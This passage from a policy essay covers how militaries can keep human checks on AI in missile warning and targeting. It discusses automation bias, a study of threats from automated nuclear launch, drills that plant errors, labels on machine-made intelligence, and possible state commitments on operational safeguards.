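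The argument for learning by use is strong where mistakes are frequent, visible and fixable, as with software that schedules aircraft repairs. It is much weaker for missile warning, where there are no real attacks to learn from and accepting one false alarm could start a nuclear war. Frequently replacing models also makes it hard to know how far to trust them. To be 95 per cent confident that a model makes fewer than one error in 1,000 reports, testers need about 3,000 representative cases in a row without an error. If the military then installs a new model, most of that evidence no longer applies, and operators are trusting the new model because of the old one's record.

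Even when neither side wants to take risks, American and Chinese officers may each speed up because they believe the other side is doing so and fear falling behind. Neither side can easily see how much checking the other has kept, so each may assume that the other has given it up.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Some governments may see an advantage in removing the human check. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation. The threat may be more convincing if the leader has handed the decision to a machine, because fear of retaliation would not stop the machine from carrying it out.

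*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that humans controlled the launch in the normal way, and others that an automated system would attack if Russian sensors detected a NATO intervention.

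Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The MPs did not find it more believable on average, but they were nine percentage points more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer.

The result for the public is fairly solid, but the one for MPs is less reliable. If about 100 MPs were divided equally between the two versions, a nine-point gap amounts to four or five people and could easily arise by chance. Respondents also had to accept that the automated system existed. A real government would have to persuade its enemy of this without handing over the source code, and it would have a strong incentive to bluff.

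Bluffing about an automated launch system would be safer than building one, because a person could still stop the launch. Removing that person makes the threat effective, but it also means that nobody could question a sensor that mistook an exercise for an intervention, and the error could start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate launches, and they urge NATO countries not to do so.

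Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs an automated system like Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, to deter nuclear attacks. An enemy who is sure of retaliation gains nothing by killing the president first. But submarines and deputies who survive the attack can provide much of the same assurance, without trusting a machine to recognise the attack. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise recommend strengthening the ability to retaliate, so that states have less reason to automate.

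### Evidence, practice and time

Explanations have a disappointing record of helping people check an AI system's conclusions. *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies published over the previous decade and found that explanations often made a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who knew little about AI. Getting users to put effort into verification looked more promising. But a warning officer may have no means of verification, so the review is better evidence against relying on explanations than for any particular military remedy.

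Labels on AI-produced intelligence would show readers where it came from. Readers of the report about the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Labels on individual claims would be more useful than a single label on the whole report. A note such as "chatbot's inference from the manifest, not confirmed by an analyst" would show a reader which claim to check and which document to open. A single label would soon mean little, because analysts may use AI on nearly every report, even if only to correct the grammar. It could also lead people to reject sound reports, as the Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments were more reluctant to act on information from a machine.

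Someone who follows up a label still needs other evidence. Strategic Air Command had it in June 1980 because some sensors sent their data there directly. Such an independent source can reduce accepted false alarms far more than a second opinion on the same data. For target lists, a small team outside the targeting staff could provide a similar check, using its own access to recent images and public websites. Palantir's added review function in Maven could do part of this job if it reads records that the original recommendation did not use.

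Klare and Liang propose a "firebreak" that separates early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a human has to carry information from one to the other. This separation is well worth having because it would stop a software fault from spreading directly into launch systems. But a person who only copies a false warning delays it without adding any evidence about whether it is true. The firebreak would work much better if that person also had to record what a second sensor showed.

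Interfaces can also require analysts to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's output. An analyst reviewing Minab would have looked at a recent, unlabelled image and written down what the building seemed to be. If the analyst had written "school", the conflict with the label "IRGC facility" would have been very hard to ignore. Reviewing 1,000 sites at two minutes each would take about 33 hours of work, which ten people could finish in half a day.

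People may not stand by their answers even when they are asked first. The students who worked with Holbrook's robot gave in more than half the time after committing to an answer, though unlike an analyst, they could not look at the image again. The software should also keep both answers so that somebody else can investigate each disagreement. The question must be about something the person can observe. If the screen had asked the officers on Vincennes what kind of aircraft was approaching, several would have answered "F-14". Asking whether it was climbing or descending would have led them to check the altitude reading.

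Supervisors can learn how often reviewers miss mistakes by running drills with planted errors, because they then know which reports are wrong. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. An intelligence agency could plant outdated records in a copy of its target database, and a warning centre could run false alerts on a simulator. The centre should never run them on live equipment, because test data on live screens caused the alarm of November 1979.

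Drills need a fairly large number of planted errors to measure how often crews catch them. A crew that catches 9 of 12 has caught 75 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be between about 43 and 95 per cent. If 20 crews had the same result, the range for the group would narrow to roughly 70 to 80 per cent. The drills must also include true warnings, or crews will learn that they can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Even a good drill cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack, so the results will probably overstate how well crews would perform in one.

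Drills can also reveal whether people feel free to use their formal authority. If crews reject bad reports in a simulator but pass them on when on duty, they probably fear the consequences of stopping. More training in scepticism would not help them much. A commander could instead promise not to punish anyone for pausing an action in good faith, and review delays and wrongful approvals with equal care.

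Time is the hardest thing to provide in missile warning, because the missile's flight time limits how much there is. Governments can make waiting safer by protecting the forces they would need to retaliate, and by keeping missile submarines away from each other's coasts. India has long urged de-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a condition that slows their launch, so that a leader could not fire within minutes of a false alarm. Its main drawback is that in a crisis both sides might hurry to restore their readiness, and each could mistake the other's preparations for an attack.

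A military planning its own attack has far more control over the timetable. It can set a minimum review time per target and leave fixed sites with old records off the first day's target list. Commanders would have to make the review time a rule, because otherwise faster software will tend to produce a longer list of targets with no more time for each one.

### A promise that covers information

Governments have some good reasons for not making their promises more detailed. If a state announces that it will never respond to a missile warning until its radars confirm the attack, an enemy will know to destroy the radars first. A promise about procedures inside a command bunker is also nearly impossible to verify from outside.

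The first of these is a reason to avoid naming particular sensors, but it does not rule out a general promise to seek confirmation from two independent sources. The United States has publicly discussed its use of two kinds of sensor since at least 1980 without making the practice useless. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to check. They still favour a binding agreement, backed by domestic law, because cheating has worse consequences for a state that has made a public commitment.

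A short article summary in the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". For example, states could promise not to present a warning to leaders as confirmed if it rests on only one kind of sensor, or on several programs analysing the same data. They could also promise that warning officers may mark a report as doubtful without permission, and that every report will show which conclusions came from a machine. States could make these promises without revealing a radar's location or a missile's range.

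Resolution 80/23 already invites nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and to describe, voluntarily, how they carry them out. They could also exchange information about failures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum for sharing information about how militaries deploy machine-learning systems, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement. Its value would depend on how quickly and honestly governments used it. If an attacker bombed a command post that the attacker's database listed as a supply depot, a message within the hour explaining the error might persuade the other side to wait, especially if earlier messages through the same channel had proved true.
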